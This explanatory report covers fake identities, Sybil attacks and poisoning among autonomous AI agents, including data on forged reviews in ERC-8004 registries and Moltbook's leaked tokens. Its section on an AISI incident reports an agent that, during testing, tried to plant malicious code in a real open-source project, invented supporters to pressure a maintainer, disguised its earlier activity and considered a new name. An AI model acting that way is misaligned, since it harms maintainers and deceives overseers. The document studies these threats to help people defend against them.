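# Identity, Sybil resistance and poisoning in open networks of autonomous agents

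## What counts as a fake identity or a poisoned contribution among AI agents?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that acts over many steps with little human supervision. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that controls it, and one principal may run many agents. In an open, or "permissionless", network, anyone may bring in an agent under a new name without an operator's approval. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as a network in which agents on people's own devices find one another, establish trust, negotiate terms and carry out open-ended tasks. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can assume that agents in such a network share an identity provider, a reputation system or a means of settling payments.

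An agent appears to the others only as an identity: a persistent name, or a cryptographic key it uses to sign messages. This raises three questions about any stranger, and a yes to one doesn't settle the others. Is the identity authentic, meaning that the party using it really controls it? Is it distinct, meaning that the party behind it isn't also behind any of the other identities? Is its contribution sound, meaning that others can safely rely on the data, code or review it supplies?

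### A marketplace for agents

In a small hypothetical marketplace, agents sell services to one another. A bookkeeping agent needs a tool that reads scanned invoices. It searches the listings, compares ratings from earlier buyers, sends a request to the seller's agent, pays a few cents and receives the result. It then leaves its own rating. No person approves the listing, the purchase or the rating.

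Such a marketplace can run on existing protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open-source standard that connects AI applications to outside data sources, tools and workflows. A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents from different vendors hand tasks to one another after reading an "agent card", a structured description of what an agent can do and how to reach it. x402 is a payment protocol in which a server answers a request with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and the buying agent resends the request with payment attached.

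These protocols leave most of the trust problem to whoever runs the marketplace. The first stable version of A2A, released in March 2026 according to the Agentic AI Foundation, added signed agent cards. A signature ties a card to a key, but a buyer cannot tell from it how many other cards the same operator has signed or whether the service works.

### Four attacks

*Impersonation* means acting under an identity that belongs to someone else. For example, an attacker might steal the key of a well-rated invoice-reading agent and sell services under its name. Digital signatures are a good defence against impersonation as long as owners keep their keys secret.

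In a *Sybil attack*, one party gains influence by controlling many identities that others take to be independent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives a simple example in which one agent owns identities A, B, C and D, and uses A, B and C to report good dealings with D. A buyer who looks up D finds a fabricated record, although every key is authentic. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested the term, after the book *Sybil*, a case study of a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder.

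*Whitewashing* means dropping an identity with a bad record and coming back under a new one. The attacker needs only one identity at a time, so counting current members does not reveal the attack. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) found that a good deal of cooperation can survive when identities are easy to replace if newcomers, including honest ones, accept poor treatment from members with established reputations.

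*Poisoning* means submitting data, model updates, messages, tools or reviews intended to corrupt what others learn or decide. The invoice tool might read 999 invoices correctly and change the bank account number on the next, or hide in its ordinary output an instruction to forward the buyer's files. Its seller can still have a single, genuine identity and a spotless record. Zhu and colleagues observe that in an agent network, one agent's output may become another's instruction, evidence, memory or grounds for payment. The damage can therefore spread well beyond the original sale. Poisoning is intentional, unlike an honest bug, but a buyer often cannot tell the two apart and needs much the same protection against both.

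Writers on agent security often merge these attacks. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) groups impersonation and swarms of Sybils together as spoofing, and Reid and colleagues treat whitewashing, the escape from a bad reputation, as one use of a Sybil attack. The attacks overlap in practice but need different remedies. Better signatures stop an impersonator but not an operator who holds a hundred valid keys of its own. A rule of one credential per person would stop that operator, and also a whitewasher if the network keeps a record of whom it has expelled. Neither measure stops a properly registered seller with only one identity from shipping a poisoned tool.

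### How fake identities multiply poison

Suppose the marketplace lets its members vote on whether to remove a suspicious listing. An attacker has listed a poisoned invoice tool, and all 100 honest agents vote to remove it. The attacker loses by 100 votes to 1 with one identity, but with 101 identities it wins by 101 to 100 and keeps the tool up without having improved it.

Honest voters are seldom unanimous, so an attacker needs fewer false identities to win. If 55 honest voters spot the problem and 45 do not, 11 false identities give the attacker a majority of 56 to 55. False identities can distort ratings in a similar way. If 100 real buyers give the tool two stars and 101 false buyers give it five, the average rises from 2 to about 3.5, and the median, which is usually harder to distort, jumps from 2 to 5.

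An obvious defense is to give newcomers less weight. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, does this and derives that an adversary with *m* Sybils gains influence of at most the order of *m* × *w*<sub>min</sub>, where *w*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest weight an identity can have. If a newcomer in the marketplace had a hundredth of the weight of an established agent, the attacker would need 10,001 identities to outvote the 100 honest agents, instead of 101. This is an improvement if identities cost something, but *Deliberative Curation* notes that a program can create thousands of agent identities at almost no cost, and it recommends limiting the registration rate and charging operators fees.

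### Why asking several parties may not help

Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by using several and comparing their outputs. The theory goes back to *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". Computer scientists therefore call a participant Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily, which includes telling different lies to different peers and colluding with other liars. A crashed computer is easier to handle because it only stops responding.

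Even one such participant can do a lot of harm. In a group of one commander and two lieutenants, suppose the first lieutenant receives an order to attack, then hears from the second that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying, or the commander is a traitor who sent two different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in either case, so no rule for reacting to them can be right in both. Lamport and colleagues showed that with unsigned messages, coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals in total. By that formula, 100 honest agents can tolerate at most 49 Byzantine identities.

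Signed messages lift this limit, because a traitor can no longer misreport what another agent sent. Every honest agent therefore ends up with the same list of votes. But if the attacker holds 101 of the 201 votes, the honest agents will all agree on the attacker's choice, even though every signature is valid.

There is also an assumption in the generals' story that is easy to miss. The number of generals is fixed from the start, and each is a separate man. In an open network the attacker picks the number. John Douceur of Microsoft Research saw what follows for peer-to-peer systems, in which computers share work without a central server. Some of these systems copy a task to several machines to guard against a corrupted result, and others split a task up so that no single machine sees all of it. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), observed that both precautions fail if the chosen machines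 turn out to be one machine under several names. He added that most earlier research on electronic identity had dealt with whether identities last and resist forgery, and had paid little attention to whether they are distinct. (He also proved that, short of unrealistic assumptions, a network without a central authority cannot rule such attacks out.)

In the marketplace, a cautious buyer might ask three randomly chosen agents to test the invoice tool before paying. An attacker with one identity can fill only one of the three places, so the other two testers outvote it. If the attacker has 900 identities alongside the 100 honest agents, it fills all three places in about 73 per cent of draws. The buyer then has three matching reports from one source, and is probably more confident than if it had asked nobody.

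### What is different about agents

Douceur's 2002 paper opens with a remark by Judith Donath, a scholar of online communities, that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Keys were already free, but time and energy were scarce, since a false reviewer had to write reviews that did not all sound alike and a false colleague had to do some plausible work. A language model can do both for very little money. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), on trust between AI agents and blockchains, notes that an agent's capabilities can be duplicated at almost no marginal cost, and that schemes which tie an identity to a unique human body or social circle do not carry over to software.

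Running many agents is also not suspicious in itself. On a website for people, a second account under another name often breaks the rules, but a company may have good reasons to run 300 purchasing agents, and coding systems routinely start several worker agents for one job. Moltbook, a social network for agents, has far more agents than researchers could trace to human owners, but that ratio alone does not show how many accounts deceive anyone. An extra identity becomes a Sybil when others take it for an independent party and its owner gains influence from the mistake. This could happen if the company's 300 agents all reviewed its own listing.

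The third difference is that the agent behind a name can change. A seller can register a valid key, build up a good reputation and then, as Ramil and colleagues warn, quietly replace the model with a malicious one. The key is unchanged and its signatures are still valid, but the ratings describe the old model. Whitewashing is the reverse, where the same agent takes a new name. A swap can also be innocent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) mentions that companies hosting models can update them without notice under the same model name, in which case even the principal may not know. Classic reputation systems were designed for fairly stable participants, and Zhang and colleagues note that these systems do not directly address replaced code.

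### What should the network count?

"One agent, one vote" is hard to implement fairly. Suppose three kinds of principal use a marketplace. A logistics company runs 300 agents, each with its own key. Forty sole traders run one agent each. An attacker runs a single program that signs with 500 different keys. All of them use the same commercial language model.

| Unit that gets a vote | Company | Traders | Attacker | Main difficulty |
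|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 300 | 40 | 500 | Anyone can make more keys for nothing |
| Running instance | 300 | 40 | 1 | Outsiders cannot see how many programs are running, and starting more is cheap |
| Model | one vote, shared by everybody | | | Unrelated principals collapse into one voter |
| Principal | 1 | 40 | 1 | Somebody must establish who stands behind each agent |

Counting keys lets the attacker decide the vote. Counting instances gives the company a large majority, at least until the attacker starts more copies. Counting principals gives the result most people would probably want in a vote about fraud. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar approach, tying every agent to a verified human principal so that a reputation system can disregard endorsements that all lead back to the same one. Counting principals is a less obvious choice for other purposes. The company would have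 only as much say as someone who sells one tool a month, even though it may account for most of the trade. A limit on server load should be based on the number of running instances, whoever owns them.

*Toward Web 4.0* surveys current standards, including ERC-8004, a scheme for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, and finds that none guarantees that agents can be counted as distinct. It considers model fingerprints, statements by operators and deposits of money as possible grounds for treating an agent as unique.

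Some decisions depend on how much evidence there is, which even a perfect count of principals doesn't measure. A buyer who collects opinions about the invoice tool may hear from separate principals who have all read the same document. Bara calls an additional report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information about the question beyond what the earlier reports contained. An honest report can meet this definition, which in symbols is *I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0, where Θ is the unknown fact, *R* the reports already in hand and *Z* the new one.

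Bara tested the effect by having a language model estimate a revenue figure from invented company memos, then pooling the estimates as if each were independent evidence. The pooled estimate came with a range that should contain the true revenue 95 per cent of the time. With one report on one memo, it did so 94 per cent of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, the rate fell to 26 per cent, because the extra reports narrowed the range but hardly improved the estimate. With 16 reports on 16 independent memos, the rate was about 93 per cent. The experiment used one small model and artificial documents, so the exact rates may differ in a real marketplace.

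Comparing the wording of the reports did not fix the error. Bara tried a filter that grouped similarly worded reports and counted each group once. Rewriting the explanations in a different style changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while increasing the number of underlying sources from one to four changed it by 0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

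## How much faking has been found in agent networks that are already running?

The invoice marketplace is hypothetical, but agents already advertise and collect reviews on ERC-8004, the scheme for registering agents on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together and anyone can read. Outsiders can therefore download every ERC-8004 registration and review, whereas a company that runs a marketplace can keep its logs private. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) downloaded these records from Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, covering the scheme's launch to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, few of which offered any service. They also concluded that most of the reviewers were working in coordinated groups, though this finding is less certain.

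### Three registries and one rule

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries that would let agents find and assess one another across company boundaries. Each registry is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that anyone can call for a small fee.

The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token and a link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. Whoever holds the token owns the registration and can transfer it. The Reputation Registry stores reviews. Each review is a number with optional tags, such as "uptime" or "revenue", and an optional link to supporting evidence. The Validation Registry is for independent checks, such as repeating an agent's work and comparing the results. Only this registry deals directly with whether a contribution is sound, and Xiong and colleagues saw no live deployment of it during their study.

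The Reputation Registry lets anyone review an agent except its registered owner and any operator the owner has authorised. The contract applies this rule to the wallet (in effect, a key with a balance) that sends the review. An owner can therefore create a second wallet, send it a few cents and use it to praise its own agent.

The specification warns that an average over all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks, and anyone who asks the contract for an average has to list the reviewers to include. The designers expected independent services to emerge to help users choose these reviewers. According to Xiong and colleagues, those services do not exist yet, although a few projects, such as Helixa on Base, ignore the raw average and compute their own scores.

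### What the registries contained

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
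| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

These figures come from Xiong and colleagues, who count an agent as live if its registration file is valid and declares at least one service. They did not test whether the services did what they advertised, so some agents they counted as live may not work. But they also treated files with the wrong text in the type field as invalid, which may have excluded some working agents, particularly on Base, where a quarter of agents had files that didn't comply.

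Most of the idle registrations are probably not fraudulent. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of agents never had a link to a file, so they offered nothing for a buyer to purchase. On BNB Smart Chain, most files were valid but listed no services, and 49,187 registrations, almost all on that chain, used the same stock description of a trading agent. Some bulk registration has an innocent explanation. An account associated with a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 to separate addresses, as a company would if it were registering agents for its customers. The number of registrations is still a very poor measure of how many agents are active.

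The reviews are harder to explain innocently. Xiong and colleagues looked for any sign that a reviewer had dealt with the agent, such as a payment code or a task number in the linked document. They found none for 95.4 per cent of reviews on Ethereum, 98.7 per cent on Base and all of those on BNB Smart Chain. Reviewers might have bought something without attaching a receipt, so the team also checked the payment history of every reviewer on Base. Only 6.2 per cent had ever sent a payment of the type that x402 uses. Some of the others may have tried a free service or paid from a different wallet, but that is unlikely to explain nearly all of them.

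Agents' scores also differed between blockchains. The team found 159 agents with reviews on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Reviewers on the two chains tend to rate different things, which would weaken the correlation even if everyone were honest. A buyer can learn little about an agent's quality from either score.

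### Moving a score with one review

The contract summarises the selected reviews by their mean. Suppose an agent has *n* reviews with mean *m*, and an attacker wants the mean to be *t*. After one more review with value *v*, the mean is

(*nm* + *v*) / (*n* + 1).

Setting this equal to *t* and solving for *v* gives

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

A single review of 5,090 would raise an invoice tool's average from 40 to 90, even if the tool already had 100 reviews (101 × 90 − 100 × 40 = 5,090). A five-star site would reject that number, but the ERC-8004 contract accepts anything from −10<sup>38</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup> because its designers wanted one field to hold ratings, response times, revenues and any other measure developers might think of.

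Honest reviews offer little protection, since the value the attacker needs grows only in proportion to their number. The most-reviewed agent in the data had 1,552 reviews with a mean of 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would have reduced that mean to zero. Xiong and colleagues calculate that an agent would need more than 10<sup>36</sup> honest reviews before the contract's limit on review values prevented such an attack.

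Letting reviewers choose their own scale can also distort ratings without an attacker. Some Ethereum reviewers used the tag "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100, so a top score of 5 lowers an average calculated out of 100. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 were labelled as revenue, so they were probably dollar amounts and not attempts to rig a rating. The suspicious activity in the study consists of large numbers of ordinary-looking scores.

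The obvious repair is to clamp the values, that is, to force each one into a fixed range such as 0 to 100. A new review can then raise the mean by at most (100 − *m*) / (*n* + 1), which for the invoice tool is about 0.6 points. To get from *m* to *t*, the attacker now needs *k* reviews of 100, where

*k* ≥ *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*).

For the invoice tool, this comes to 500 reviews instead of one. To lower a score to *t*, an attacker needs *k* ≥ *n*(*m* − *t*) / *t* reviews of zero. Lowering the score of the agent with 1,552 reviews to 90 would take 171 of them, and lowering it to 50 would take 1,549, but no number of them would lower it to exactly zero.

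Clamping therefore means an attacker needs more fake reviews when there are more honest ones, but the attack can still be very cheap. At the median fee on Base, 500 reviews cost $1.35 and 1,549 cost about $4.20. On Ethereum, 500 would cost $27.50. The contract also lets one wallet review the same agent repeatedly, so the attacker doesn't need 500 identities.

Clamping helps least when an agent has few reviews, which is usually the case. The average rated agent had two reviews on Ethereum, about four on Base and about seven on BNB Smart Chain. If an agent has a single honest review of 80, one false review of 100 raises its average to 90, with or without a clamp. Xiong and colleagues chose 90 as the threshold for a trusted agent and found that the median agent could cross it with one review at the top of the normal scale. The costs in the table are the fee for posting that review.

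Forging a score on Base cost $0.0027, while the median amount that paid agents there had received was $0.70, about 259 times as much. The median leaves out payments made through shared wallets or escrow, so many agents earned more than it shows. Still, such a low figure suggests that few buyers had yet lost much by trusting a forged score. The cost of forging would be the same if the agents were earning thousands of dollars.

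### Are the flagged reviewers really fake?

A new wallet on these blockchains normally needs some currency to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to whoever first funded it, then to that funder's first funder, and so on back to a root. If A first funded B and B first funded C, B and C belong to the same group. The team also merged groups across the three blockchains when they traced back to the same address. It flagged reviewers who shared a root with others, which gave the shares of 73.5, 59.2 and 90.6 per cent.

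Twenty wallets funded from the same source may belong to one operator, or to twenty strangers who bought their first coins on the same exchange, because exchanges commonly pay out many customers' withdrawals from a few wallets of their own. A platform that gives new users a little money for fees would also look like one operator with many wallets. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts because they consider these infrastructure, but neither their main text nor their appendices describe a filter for exchange wallets. Tracing the money back to a root wallet groups even more unrelated people together, since anyone who passes coins from an exchange on to a friend brings the friend into the group. The test also misses an operator who funds each wallet from a different source.

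The flagged share is therefore the share of reviewers with a common source of money, and other evidence is needed to tell whether they act together. On BNB Smart Chain, there is clear evidence that they do. One funder links 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the reviews on the chain. They wrote 6,295 of these in a single day, and 73 per cent of their scores were exactly 70, which would not happen if they were unrelated customers of an exchange.

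The published examples from the other two chains cover much less. On Ethereum, nine linked reviewers wrote 90 reviews of three agents and gave a score of 100 in 89 per cent of them. On Base, 80 wallets each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 then never made another transaction. One script almost certainly controlled them all. But these wallets received their first money through a smart contract, and the test excludes funders of that type, so they don't directly support the figure of 90.6 per cent. They also wrote only 800 of Base's 122,798 reviews. Xiong and colleagues report repeated scores and tags in the largest funding groups generally, but don't estimate how many innocent reviewers the test catches.

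One result in their appendices suggests that the number could be large. On Base, 770 reviews cite proof of a payment, and the test flags 92.6 per cent of them, the same rate as for reviews that cite no evidence. Xiong and colleagues take this to mean that a cited payment is no sign of honesty, because reviewers fill in the field themselves and nobody checks it. Yet 669 of the reviews contain a code that matches a real payment on the blockchain. Some reviewers may have copied a stranger's code, and some operators may have paid their own agents. But many of the reviewers may also have been real customers whom the test flagged along with almost everyone else.

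It is also unclear what some of the flagged reviewers were trying to achieve. On Ethereum, they appear to have been trying to raise agents' scores. Of the rated agents there that declared a service, 81 per cent had flagged reviews, and where other reviews remained, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 15.9 points. On BNB Smart Chain, removing flagged reviews raised the typical score by about 10 points, and an owner is unlikely to pay for reviews that lower an agent's score. Those reviews may have come from a platform's automatic grading system, or from someone who wanted to make the registry look busy.

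Removing the flagged reviews left most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no reviews. (A second table in the paper gives slightly different shares of 15.5, 72.3 and 89.4 per cent.) This fairly reflects how little independent opinion there was on BNB Smart Chain, but it is closer to a worst case for Base. The main evidence that scores on Base mean little is the missing payments and the incompatible scales, neither of which depends on the funding test.

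### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues make these recommendations for future versions of the standard:

- Define one test of whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it from searches.
- Give each tag a fixed unit and range that the contract enforces, with one standard tag for an overall rating.
- Replace the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. One wallet on Base had reviewed the same agent 1,181 times.
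- Require a link to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least show separately how many reviews have one.
- Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for instance through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer forfeits.
- Provide a default filter against Sybils, including caps on the total influence of wallets with the same funder.
- Let reputations move between blockchains only once the scores on each are reliable.

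Fixed ranges and verified payments look like the safest of these, since they don't require anyone to guess who is behind a wallet. The cap per funder would build the funding test's weakness into the standard. Everyone who first bought coins on the same large exchange might have to share one allowance, while an attacker with several sources of money would get several allowances.

The clamp would restore a limit from an earlier draft on Ethereum's standards site, which required scores to be between 0 and 100. That draft also required reviewers to have signed permission from the agent under review. The contracts that Xiong and colleagues studied had neither requirement. Requiring permission would have made it harder for strangers to flood a competitor with bad reviews, but it would also have let agents choose their critics. It would not have stopped owners from praising themselves, and the draft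 acknowledged that Sybil attacks were still possible.

Work on the standard has since turned to other problems. In mid-2026, contributors to the *ERC-8004* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum were debating the Validation Registry, including how several validators could act together and how to record whether a validator had repeated the work or only judged it. A separate draft, *ERC-8259*, proposes collateral, statements from trusted issuers, or both as conditions for registering an agent. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind ERC-8004 and took its comments into account, but the October 2026 version of their paper still describes the open review rules as current.

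### Moltbook's missing crowd

Moltbook, the social network for agents, became famous in late January 2026 with a claim of 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, disclosed that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. The researchers found about 17,000 human owners in it, or one for every 88 agents. They contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last security gap about three hours later.

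Moltbook did not limit the rate of registration, so a few lines of code could create millions of accounts. It also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI, and a person could post as one with a simple web request. Fortune (2026) quoted Gal Nagli of Wiz, who described the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

The ratio of agents to owners weakens the claim that Moltbook was a vast society of independent machines. But owning many agents is not in itself an attack, and Moltbook had not promised one agent per person. The average also doesn't show how the agents were distributed. If one owner had registered a million of them with a script, the other owners would have had about 29 each. The 17,000 figure counts owner accounts, so the number of people could be lower.

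A Sybil attack on Moltbook would most likely have been aimed at getting attention, because agents vote on posts and accumulate "karma". A researcher could look for attacks by checking whether agents with the same owner voted for one another unusually often, but Wiz published no such analysis. One record in its disclosure shows an agent with a karma score of 502,223 and only 18 followers, which is odd. But any visitor could have edited the database, so the score may not reflect votes at all.

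The disclosure does establish a failure of authenticity. The database contained every agent's secret token, and anyone who had a token could post as that agent. Accounts with one honest owner and a good record were as exposed as accounts that belonged to a fleet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* treats the leak as a route to large-scale impersonation.

### An agent that invented its own supporters

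People probably set up most of the fleets on Moltbook, and a simple script could have produced the reviews on ERC-8004. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found an agent that had created false identities without being instructed to.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. The testers ran it 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, they gave the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It proposed the change publicly, looked up the project's maintainers, and invented several identities to press one of them to approve it. The maintainer refused.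 After someone questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name.

This attack combined Sybils and poison, as in the invoice marketplace, and whitewashing remained available as a fallback. But the false supporters had to persuade a maintainer who could reply to them, whereas a fake review on ERC-8004 can be just a number.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That fraction should not be read as a rate for agents in general, or even for Mythos 5, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and the runs did not stay separate. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and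 used them. Counting accounts would have given the wrong number of agents, since one agent first used several accounts and several agents then shared them.

AISI also reports that in some runs a faulty prompt made the agent wrongly believe that it had to break the rules to solve the task, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told them not to deceive people. The evidence is mixed on whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people rather than characters in a test. AISI found no resulting harm and no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, and it cannot say how likely such behaviour would be under other conditions. The incident shows that a model available to testers in mid-2026 could devise and carry out this kind of attack, but it provides almost no evidence about how often agents do so in ordinary use.

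The attack failed because the maintainer did not treat the number of supporters as a reason to accept the code. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A project that automatically accepted any change with three approvals, regardless of which accounts gave them, would not have had that human check.

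## Why can an open network not rule out fake identities by itself?

A project that accepts code after three approvals needs a way to tell whether the three accounts belong to three different parties. Its software can check only the messages those accounts send. Douceur proved in 2002 that, with messages alone, one party can pass for several unless a trusted authority vouches for identities, or all participants have similar resources and prove it at the same time.

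### A friendly network with no authority

In Douceur's model, each entity is connected to a shared communication cloud. For the invoice marketplace, a principal and all the computers it controls are best treated as one entity. Every message reaches all the other entities within a fixed time, though not always in the same order. Correct entities follow the rules and present one identity each. Faulty entities can do anything their resources allow except break standard cryptography.

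The model excludes direct cables between entities, because a cable would show the entity at one end that a separate machine was at the other. In most respects, though, the model's network is easier to defend than the real internet, where messages get lost and attackers can jam connections. This strengthens the result, since an attack that succeeds under these conditions will also succeed under worse ones.

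Without an authority to ask, an entity can either test a stranger directly or rely on identities it has already accepted. Douceur proved two lemmas about each approach.

### Testing strangers directly

Two identities can show that they are separate only by doing something that one entity could not do alone, so a test has to use up some resource. A tester could demand a quick reply, which takes bandwidth, or ask each identity to store a large block of random data and return excerpts. It could also send each identity a random number *y* and ask for *x* and *z* such that a hash (a fixed-length value computed from the input) of *x*, *y* and *z* joined together ends in a given number of zero bits. The only way to find them is trial and error, and each extra zero bit doubles the expected work, but checking an answer takes a single hash.

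A test of identity must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with *r* times that participant's resources can pass it *r* times, rounded down, and hold that many identities. A well-designed test can limit the attacker to that number, but lowering it further would shut out honest participants.

The tests must also happen at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can use one laptop to pass as one identity after another for as long as the network admits newcomers. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored data and expel any identity that fails. But they work only if the data fills most of a participant's disk, which leaves little room for useful work.

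### Relying on other people's tests

In a large network, no member can test every other member, so a member might instead accept any newcomer that *q* already accepted identities vouch for. But *q* or more colluding attackers can each obtain one identity honestly, then together vouch for as many invented identities as they like.

A smaller group can do the same if it has enough resources. One unit here is the amount the weakest honest participant has. Each attacker gets as many identities as it has units, rounded down, so it loses less than one identity to rounding. A group whose combined units equal *q* plus the number of attackers will therefore get at least *q* identities. With *q* = 5, three attackers with eight units between them have enough.

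Vouching can fail even if every voucher is honest. Suppose 1,000 honest parties run their tests at different times, again with *q* = 5. An attacker with the resources of a single ordinary participant can divide these parties into 200 groups of five and pass each group's tests under a different name. It ends up with 200 identities, each with five truthful vouchers. In general, if *C* is the set of honest parties, the attacker gets |*C*|/*q* identities, rounded down. Raising *q* to 50 would cut the number to 20, but every honest newcomer would then have to pass 50 tests.

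The remedy is for all honest parties to test at the same time, but a newcomer would then face 1,000 puzzles. Douceur's puzzle lets the newcomer answer every tester at once by joining all their random numbers into one string and finding one further number that makes the hash of the whole string end in zeros. An attacker might try to combine a single tester's puzzles for several fake identities in the same way, but the tester would notice that the solved strings were identical. Storage tests probably can't be combined like this, because each tester's data takes up its own space.

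### From bad identities to bad entities

Guarantees for distributed systems often hold only while fewer than some fraction of the participants are bad. In the Byzantine generals problem with unsigned messages, that fraction is one third. The system counts identities, but an estimate of how many participants are dishonest usually counts the entities behind them.

Suppose that a fraction *b* of entities are attackers with *g* identities each, and that every honest entity has one. The share of bad identities is

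*gb* / (*gb* + 1 − *b*).

Requiring this to be at most *p* and solving for *b* gives

*b* ≤ *p* / (*g*(1 − *p*) + *p*).

For *p* = 1/3 and *g* = 50, the limit is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Ten attackers with 50 identities each would make up exactly a third of a network with 1,000 honest members. If each attacker had 200 identities, as in the example with five vouchers, three attackers would exceed a third, with 600 of 1,600 identities.

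Douceur gives the simpler figure *p*/*g*, or 0.67 per cent for the same numbers. This is slightly too strict because it ignores that fake identities also increase the total. The exact limit is at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as high, which is 1.5 times for *p* = 1/3. The difference hardly matters when *g* has no upper bound, as when tests happen at different times or enough vouchers collude.

### What the proof leaves open

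A network can still rely on a trusted authority, perhaps without its designers noticing. CFS, an early system for cooperative file storage, identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it depended on ICANN, the body that oversees their allocation. Douceur warned that unrelated changes can undermine such an arrangement. For example, a proposed privacy feature for IPv6, the newer address system, would have removed much of the central allocation that CFS assumed.

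Requiring a phone number limits fake identities less than it appears to, because one number can often verify several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on Google accounts, in which 58 per cent of the abusive accounts were tied to numbers that supported five or more accounts. The paper also studies Tor, a volunteer-run anonymity network, which raised its limit on relays per internet address from two to eight. In the paper's model, this change made taking over a quarter of the directories for Tor's hidden services between 8 and 72 per cent cheaper, depending on the price of an address relative to a relay.

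Douceur's model doesn't include geography, which offers another way around his result. In *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks*, Bazzi and Konjevod start with two honest "beacons", A and B, at a distance *d* from each other, and a single attacker within *d*/2 of A. The attacker can delay its replies to seem farther away, but it can't make a message arrive early to seem nearer, so none of its identities can prove that they are within *d*/2 of B. A buyer who gives the same job to some identities near A and others near B knows that at least one group is free of the attacker, but not which. Bazzi and Konjevod extend the method to several attackers and dishonest beacons. But the method can't detect that identities in different places have the same owner, so an operator who rents a server near each beacon can appear in both groups.

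The remaining option is to rely on a scarce resource that participants hold in nearly equal amounts. Everyone must prove at the same time that they have it, and if the network relies on vouching, it must require more participants to vouch for each identity than there are attackers in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for large networks. This was a judgement about the networks of 2002, not part of the proof, and it is worth reassessing now that agents can rent identical computers by the minute.

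### Do agents on rented computers meet the conditions?

Specialised hardware has a large advantage in ordinary hash puzzles. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Identity Creation*, estimate that one high-end graphics card does the work of about 3,500 honest processor cores, and a specialised mining chip that of 65 million. They propose replacing these puzzles with a verifiable delay function, a calculation whose steps must be done one after another, so extra processors don't speed it up. Differences in processor speed are then no longer a great obstacle, because the fastest ordinary processor has an advantage of only two to eight times, and they assume about 28 times for a hypothetical custom chip.

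In this scheme, a public source announces a new random number at the start of each period. Every identity must combine it with its own key, run the calculation and submit the result to a public log before the deadline. Nobody can start early or use one result for two identities. Anyone can check a result in 15 to 33 milliseconds, so honest parties don't have to run separate tests or vouch for one another, and the attack on uncoordinated testers no longer works. In a trial with two-second periods, each core kept exactly one identity active, compared with almost 80,000 on one core when identities only had to sign a message.

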